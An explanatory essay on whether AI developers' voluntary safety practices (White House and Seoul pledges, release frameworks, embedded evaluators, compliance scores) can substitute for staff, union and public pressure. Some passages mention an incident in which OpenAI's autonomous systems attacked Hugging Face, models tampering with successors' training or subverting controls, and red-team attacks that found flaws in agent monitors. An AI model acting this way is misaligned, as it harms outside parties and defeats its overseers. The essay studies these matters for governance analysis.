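# Whether voluntary safety practices by AI developers can substitute for collective political action

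## Voluntary safety practices, collective action and accountability

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and much of their safety work is voluntary. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish policies on what they will do if the tests find any, and invite outside researchers to look for faults. Critics argue that a company is accountable only when people outside its management can make it answer for its conduct, and they look to organised staff, unions, voters and public campaigns to do this. The debate is over whether voluntary practices can replace this pressure, and whether they weaken it or help it develop.

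A *voluntary safety practice* is any testing, safeguard, policy or disclosure that an AI developer adopts by choice and can change or drop without legal penalty. A promise that a company makes at a government's request is still voluntary if breaking it carries no legal penalty, but a published safety policy stops being voluntary wherever a statute requires one. *Collective political action* means people acting together to change what companies or governments do, through staff letters, strikes, unions, campaigns, votes or laws. A complaint signed by forty engineers therefore counts, while one engineer complaining to a manager does not.

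### From the White House to Seoul

The present arrangement dates from 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight pledges. Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, with some of the testing done by independent experts, and to report publicly what the systems can and cannot do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and to give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, made the same pledges that September.

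The pledges left much unspecified. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that companies had pledged to red-team their own systems, or attack them to find weak points, but the pledges did not explain how the results should affect the decision to release.

The next round of promises, made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, addressed that gap. Sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Chinese, Middle Eastern, American and European developers, which the UK government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, called a world first. Each signatory agreed to publish a *frontier safety framework* before the next summit, in France. Such a framework is a developer's written policy on which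 model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Companies committed to name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how they chose them. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Pre-release testing and the safety framework are the clearest examples of voluntary practice. An equally clear example of collective action came on 4 June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, when current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, the employees wrote that the companies hold much private information about the risks of their systems, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil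 society. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other routes have failed.

Staff at Google DeepMind in the UK have since taken a route with stronger legal backing. On 12 November 2026 two unions applied on their behalf to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that resolves disputes between British employers and unions. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED, says the unions want the committee to confirm that there is enough support for a ballot. It adds that the company would be legally bound to respect the result and that about 1,000 staff would qualify. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the figure at 1,200.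 The organisers who spoke to Steinhorn want a right to refuse some work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that would let militaries automate killing. Google DeepMind told WIRED that it had listened to staff on both sides and had acted in good faith throughout.

The employer will have to bargain if the unions succeed, but the people who signed the 2024 letter could only make a request. Much collective action likewise has no legal force and, when it works, does so through embarrassment or the fear of losing staff. Compulsion therefore does not neatly separate collective action from voluntary practice.

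### Accountability, and five questions to ask about it

Almost everyone in this debate claims to favour accountability, but they mean different things by it. One of the three outcomes promised in the Seoul commitments is that organisations "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. Under that heading, the signatories agree to keep their own internal governance under review and to give people roles and resources for it.

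Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. He describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single person such as a journalist.

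Bovens makes two points that matter for AI companies. The first is that transparency is not the same as accountability. Publishing information helps a forum do its work but does not guarantee that anybody in particular will examine it. The second is that accountability requires possible consequences. Scholars had disagreed over whether a relation without possible sanctions could count as accountability, and Bovens sided with those who thought it could not, since without them there is only "non-committal provision of information". He chose the softer word "consequences" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no power to punish but still get people redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

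Voluntary arrangements can count as accountability under this definition, because Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits. But the actor must feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to give whatever account it likes. Bovens also doubts how often interest groups and the general public can really judge or sanction the bodies that report to them.

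Bovens was classifying public institutions. For an arrangement meant to govern a whole industry, his definition can be turned into five questions:

1. Who learns what happened?
2. Who sets the standard?
3. Who judges whether the company met it?
4. What follows from failure?
5. Which companies does the arrangement cover?

Three of these questions (who learns, who judges, what follows) come more or less directly from Bovens's account of how a forum works. The question about standards comes from his remark that different forums apply different criteria to the same conduct. The question about coverage goes beyond his account, because he examines one actor and one forum at a time. An arrangement could hold every participating company closely to account and still not cover the company that does the damage.

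Under the Seoul text, companies undertake to tell the public how they are carrying out their commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Home governments may get more detail. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and assesses whether a model has crossed them. It also undertakes to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in that assessment. The text covers only the organisations that have signed it and contains no penalty for failure. A company could still keep every promise under these terms, but if it did not, any response would have to come from outside the text, for example from reporters, customers or the company's own staff.

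### What "substitute" can mean

In economics, a substitute does the same job as another good and so reduces the need for it, while a complement makes the other good work better. Someone who proposes voluntary practice as a substitute for political action may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose a restaurant hires its own hygiene inspector in a city that is thinking of setting up a public inspectorate. One claim is that the private inspector *does the same job* as a public one would. The five questions are a way to test this claim by comparing the two. For example, both might find the same problems, but only the public inspector could close the kitchen.

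Another claim is that voluntary safety practices make collective political action unnecessary. This also requires that developers without such practices pose little danger, and that people want nothing from political action except safe models. The second condition is doubtful, because people organise over matters that safety tests don't cover. The DeepMind staff object to certain customers and uses, and would presumably go on objecting even if every model passed every test. Someone who thinks the danger is too small to need either voluntary practices or political action could accept this claim while rejecting the claim that the two do the same job.

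The remaining claim, that private inspection makes a public inspectorate *less likely*, is a prediction about politics. It could be true even if the private inspector were useless, as long as the city council felt reassured. Critics worry most about this case, in which companies head off regulation with measures that are no substitute for it. Private inspection could also make a public inspectorate more likely, if private inspectors worked out methods that the city later wrote into law. In 2023, Ee and O’Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether the White House pledges would be a building block for regulation or a blocker to it.

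Whether voluntary practices work and whether a legislature would have acted without them are questions that need different kinds of evidence. A record of companies keeping their promises helps answer the first but is very little help with the second.

### Exit, voice and the free rider

Two ideas from social science explain much of how outside pressure forms, and why it often fails to.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee finds another job, which he called *exit*. Or they can stay and complain, propose changes and protest, which he called *voice*. People mostly use exit in markets and voice in politics. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most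 may leave first, and the organisation loses its most determined critics.

AI researchers are well placed for exit, since employers compete for them. That strengthens their position in an argument with management, but it also tempts them to leave without arguing. The general public has little opportunity for exit. Someone who has never bought AI products cannot stop buying them, and cannot leave a society that AI is changing. Such a person has little recourse except voice, which needs many people to be effective.

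*The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), made famous the difficulty of getting enough people to act together. Social scientists had tended to assume that people with a common interest would act together to pursue it. Olson argued that this does not follow, even when everyone in the group is rational and agrees on the goal. A later encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide the outcome. So he keeps his money and hopes that the others pay, which makes him a *free rider*.

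Suppose an action costs the person who takes it an amount *c* and is worth *B* in total to a group of *n* similar people. That person's share of the benefit is *B/n*, so someone thinking only of personal gain acts only if *B/n* is greater than *c*. If the action costs $10 and is worth $1,000 to the group, the person who acts gets back $100 in a group of ten but a tenth of a cent in a group of a million.

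Olson saw two ways to overcome free-riding. The group can be small enough that each member's share of the benefit makes contributing worthwhile and members can bargain with one another. Or it can offer *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether an individual contributes. Unions used such an incentive when they made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations use them when they give members insurance or journals.

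The theory applies to the companies as well as to their critics. If one developer's careful work raises public trust in AI generally, rivals can benefit without taking the same care, and competition may strengthen the temptation to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the parallel case of air pollution, where each person gains from everyone else's restraint, and laws exist to force people to pollute less. Still, there are few frontier developers, and Olson thought small groups capable of some voluntary cooperation, though usually less than would be best for the group. Their small number also helps them lobby, because a few large firms can organise far more easily than millions of consumers. Olson concluded that collective action on the whole tends to favour those already established.

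The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalled that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In that strict form, it is hard to reconcile with the fact that people signed the 2024 letter, some of whom said they feared retaliation. Olson accepted that altruists might act for a group but doubted that this mattered much in practice. However, he was thinking chiefly of economic interests, and he noted that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic or religious bodies. A staff campaign against military contracts seems to me to resemble wage bargaining only in its legal form, because the staff's motives are closer to those of people supporting a cause.

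The organisers may use the methods of wage bargaining, but most of the benefits they seek would go to other people. Olson's prediction that nobody will take part therefore applies less strongly here than it would to a tariff, though it still has some force. Olson expected highly trained professionals to organise early, but KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes how Silicon Valley's white-collar staff have mostly stayed outside organised labour, though AI is now giving some of them a reason to reconsider.

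### The main positions

One view is that self-regulation is enough, because developers understand their systems best and have commercial reasons to keep them safe. OpenAI came close to this view in its response to the 2024 letter. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that safety was critical to its business and that staff already had an anonymous hotline and other internal channels. But the spokesperson also said OpenAI had been among the first in the industry to call for government regulation, so the company was not arguing for self-regulation alone.

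*Self-regulation is a first step towards law.* The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the companies' pledges "an important bridge to government action". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in similar terms, but insisted that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

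Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states often prefer to rely on powerful companies than to constrain them, because the companies add to national strength. Reis therefore argues that organised pressure from the people who build the systems should complement regulation, and cites the Google employees who in 2018 pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military AI programme.

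The view that only public power will do rests mainly on the free-rider problem. A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it, and staff can press only their own employer, whereas a law can reach a company that has made no commitment and has no organised workforce. The difficulty, which Reis raises, is that a government with the power to constrain AI companies may also have strong reasons not to use it.

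## How a company's own safety process reaches a release decision

A frontier model goes through several rounds of checks before the public can use it, and the company that built it runs most of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes three stages. During research, staff keep a new model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use the model in their work, while the company tests its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) and watches its behaviour closely. External deployment makes the model available to the public, including people who want to misuse it.

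Outside testers used to come in only at the end of this process. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late. A model used inside the company can do damage before its release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the more intrusive evaluations itself, but the example supports it well.

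### From a test result to a system card

Besides red-teaming their models, companies run capability tests, which check whether a model could do something dangerous at all. Anthropic, for example, asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological weapons. Testers can't have people try this, so they give the model tasks that stand in for parts of the work.

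A low score on a capability test is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out (the problem of *elicitation*). Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes a self-review from October 2024, in which the company admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as counting the model's best answer from several tries or asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but an outsider who saw only the scores could not have checked this.

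If the tests suggest danger, the company adds safeguards and then attacks those as well. Anthropic's plan from the same month had four layers, meant mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons:

1. Access controls match the level of protection to the user, so that a vetted researcher can do things that an anonymous customer cannot.
2. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to spot harmful content, screen questions and answers as they pass.
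3. Slower monitoring looks through the traffic afterwards for anything they missed.
4. Staff patch any new *jailbreak*, a trick for getting round the safeguards.

Anthropic now also runs a bug bounty programme for outsiders who find jailbreaks.

The company reports the results in a *system card*, which it publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can learn a great deal from a good system card that they could not have found out themselves. However, by the time they read it, the company has already decided to release the model. The rules for that decision are in a separate document.

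### Who signs off at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It lists four capabilities that call for stronger precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering known weapons and the other novel ones. The third is a misaligned system's ability to sabotage sensitive work entrusted to it. The fourth is automated research. Anthropic will treat that threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

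For each capability, the policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens elsewhere and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For automated research, the industry column calls for a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own column lists ambitious security research, full logs of all critical development work, and in-house attackers who are better at finding jailbreaks than participants in its bounty programme. The company writes that it cannot commit to the industry column on its own. This is a retreat from earlier versions of the policy, in which it promised to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever its rivals did.

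Anthropic sets dated goals for the items in its own column in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and publicly grades its progress. It calls these goals "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of them. One was to launch the security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. The company also promises to try not to lower goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

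Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, on a schedule separate from its model releases. In it, the company presents the evidence on each threat, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. An ordinary release comes with only a system card, but Anthropic must publish a new analysis if a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. If a model in internal use raises the risk significantly, Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish.

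In-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. After deciding, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The company needs approval from the board and the Trust only when its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway.

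Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their formal verdict therefore arrives after the two executives have decided, although the executives will usually have heard some informal outside comments. Anthropic says it will try to get the review earlier so that the board and the Trust can consider it. The policy requires such a review only if both the model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has cut so much from the public report that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

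Anthropic has done more than this minimum. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, had not crossed the automated-research threshold in force at the time, but it still gave that month's Risk Report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's reviewers had five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside review ought to work this way, and few outsiders could have done it. But METR published in May, about three months after the model's release, so its review could improve the report but came too late to affect the launch.

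### Interpreting and amending the policy

The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and these can decide whether a threshold applies at all. The clearest example is the threshold for automated research. In February Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In July it revised the threshold. Under the new wording, even if AI tools make progress far faster than it would otherwise have been, the threshold is not crossed if other things slow down enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the company whose models the threshold is meant to constrain.

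The same two executives propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions in under three years, five of them since February. It publishes each one with a list of changes, which makes the policy much easier to follow. Some changes give outsiders more power, such as the one in April 2026 that let the Trust demand a review and approve the reviewers. Others relax rules that had proved awkward. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. In the next version it extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse.

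In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz accepts that a company must be able to loosen its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones. But he argues that a promise made in advance is worth much less if the company can rewrite the rule just when it is about to apply. He therefore wants a far higher bar for changes that respond to a pending event, even when the old rule has come to look silly.

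### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's internal reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) described as a cross-company body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, this group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or their appointee decides whether to release a model and which remaining risks to accept. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

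The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework relied more on committees. Once a model reached what Google calls a critical capability level, the company could make it generally available only after a corporate governance body had accepted the *safety case*, a written argument that the risk is tolerable. The possible bodies were internal councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

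OpenAI's board has explicit power to reverse a release. Anthropic's policy guarantees its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust a vote only when the case for release depends on what competitors are doing. At Google, a committee must approve a release before it goes ahead. In all three companies, the decision belongs to people who were not chosen by staff, customers or the public.

Some of this work is now required by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its voluntary policy, covers the catastrophic and systemic risks addressed by California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic likewise handles California's requirements in separate documents and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy for the measures it considers most important. Keeping the documents separate is convenient for lawyers and leaves each company freer to change its voluntary policy.

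### What it is like to raise a concern before a launch

Written procedures give little idea of how hard it is for an employee to slow a launch. The best-known evidence, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), is now rather old. Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development and found that companies' policies, daily practices and results did not match.

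The interviewees met three obstacles. Their companies revolved around product launches, so release dates tended to take priority over ethical questions. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships these employees relied on to get things done. As a result, people who raised problems took considerable personal risks, and the risk was greatest for those from marginalised backgrounds.

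The study covers ethics staff at technology companies in general and predates most frontier developers' safety frameworks. Its small set of interviews cannot show how common these experiences were. Later frameworks address part of the problem. Thresholds give safety staff something measurable to point to, and a required sign-off gives them a place in the launch schedule. Neither protects them from a reorganisation, and a sign-off would not help much with concerns outside the listed thresholds, which include many ethical objections.

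### Evaluators inside the building

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who has staff-like access inside an AI company, on terms the company has agreed to. These arrangements were rare until the autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

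Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to answer to the public for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company says evaluators can look at this material on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions.

METR has the best terms so far. Six of its staff work at Anthropic with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

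That power can matter a great deal. On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This is a real drawback, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

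How evaluators are funded is another problem. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consulting firm it named as an embedded evaluator in September. It also reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet.

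OpenAI introduced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group explains that it will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them, from training through to internal use.
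- **METR** will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within the agreed access, it sets its own priorities.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar faults.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

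Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves individual staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and controls the wording of its report. However, OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings, and Transluce can appeal to it in a dispute. The pilot is short, at six weeks. A fuller assessment in early 2027 depends on details that the two sides have yet to settle, so OpenAI could in effect end the relationship by not agreeing to them.

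Under an unusual rule in its terms, shown in Mowshowitz's quotations from the group, Apollo cannot publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its findings. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unflattering.

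Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI announced in September include a period for fixing problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. The delay would do less good if assessors found that a company had misjudged a risk and the public needed to know before the next release.

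In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said these arrangements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scopes and noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

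### Putting the five questions to the process

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the complete Risk Report, though until July the policy had promised it to all staff with ordinary clearance. Evaluators also see much of what the public cannot. METR's *Updates* include two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. This technical knowledge is the best thing that voluntary practice produces. No journalist or union could have found these vulnerabilities from outside, and a legislature would have had trouble knowing what to ask for.

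The company sets the standard and can change it. Outside experts may influence the thresholds, but none of them votes on the final text.

A company's executives first judge whether it has met its own safety requirements, and reviewers such as METR may then disagree publicly. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether its decisions were good. A company could pass such a check every year and still seriously misjudge a risk.

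Anthropic promises to take corrective action if it confirms an internal report that it has broken its policy, and to tell the board if the breach involves a material safety risk. It "may" tell the public. An evaluator can embarrass a company but cannot stop it from releasing a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. By Bovens's definition, then, the company faces a forum that can question and judge it, but most consequences depend on the board or on outsiders who read the findings and act on them.

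Voluntary outside review covers only the companies that agree to it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but an uninvited tester has no access to a developer's training records or monitoring systems. Laws that require audits will eventually reach some companies that would not have volunteered.

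Neither the companies nor their evaluators present the process as a replacement for outside control. Transluce writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public accountability and oversight. Anthropic goes further in its own policy, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide which of their safety arguments are good enough.

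## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Outsiders usually have to rely on what an AI company publishes to judge whether it has kept its promises. The White House pledges are a good test case because every signatory made essentially the same promises and no company can rewrite the text later. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the pledges. They then checked each company against every indicator, looking for evidence in what the company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company had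 some control over its own score.

Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and gave a source and a quotation for each judgement. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, about three in four, and the whole group settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the pledges.

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off, scored 13%, and the other nine scored between 37% and 53%.

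Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. All sixteen described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. All sixteen also earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to give the government non-public information about their models. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety tests. Microsoft and Nvidia published some safety results for their flagship models but didn't earn the point because they published nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

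The worst results were for protecting model weights, a serious gap because a thief with the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. They count Palantir as a zero in those figures, but in their detailed tables they give it full marks by default because it is not known to develop frontier models. With full marks for Palantir, the average is 23% and ten companies are at zero. No company earned all three available points with evidence.

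### How one score arises

One of those three points concerns employees who might steal or leak a model. The companies had pledged to establish "a robust insider threat detection program" to match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues tested whether each company runs such a programme for its models or AI services.

Anthropic was the only company to score, apart from Palantir, which received default marks. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. OpenAI got a zero because the researchers found no evidence of one. Nvidia and Salesforce sell insider threat detection to other businesses, but they also got zeros because neither clearly stated that it used the service to protect its own AI.

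Each indicator is worth one thirtieth of the total. If OpenAI had published a sentence describing an insider threat programme, its overall score would have risen from 83.3% to 86.7%, and its score for protecting model weights from 67% to 100%. If OpenAI already had such a programme, it could have gained these points without changing anything it did internally.

### What the scores can't show

A zero may therefore mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven commitments without publicizing it and still scored badly, and it might have had good security reasons for keeping quiet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that at least one company disclosed enough to meet each of the weight-security indicators, so the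 others could probably say more without helping thieves. That is a fair criticism of the companies' secrecy, but a zero still doesn't show that a company broke its promise.

Scores can also make a company look better than its conduct warrants. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models to watermark. Palantir received half of its 14 points by default and earned the other seven on the 23 indicators that applied to it, a score of 30%.

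It also isn't always clear which models the companies' promises covered. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues reasonably scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, but an early signatory with a weaker model could argue that the pledges never applied to it.

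It is hardest to establish whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the pledges better. If so, their high scores may largely reflect what sort of company signs early. Measuring the effect of signing would require a record of what each company did beforehand or a comparison with similar companies that never signed, and a single set of scores from the end of 2024 provides neither.

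The researchers make three recommendations for future commitments:

1. **Be precise.** Each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
2. **Fit the company.** A promise to guard model weights means little from a business that mostly doesn't build models. The White House did better with its 2024 pledges on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks to suit their different platforms.
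3. **Let the public check.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment. The report should also help readers see whether the company changed its behaviour because of the promise.

Anthropic already has a web page that lists each of its commitments alongside the actions it has taken. If every company did this, outsiders could better judge whether each one keeps its promises. But none of the recommendations would penalize a company for failing to do so.

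### The 2026 grades

More recent evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its latest grades in July. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

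The experts could consider conduct that contradicted a company's documents, which Wang and colleagues' scoring rules did not allow. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, scored reasonably well on paper, but the Future of Life Institute says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But readers cannot trace a C or a D to a particular document, as they can with a zero for insider threats. Several of the experts also campaign on AI risk, and a less worried panel might have given higher marks, especially for *existential safety*, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

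The table gives the Future of Life Institute's grades for the nine companies. The last column shows which of them signed the 2024 Seoul commitments.

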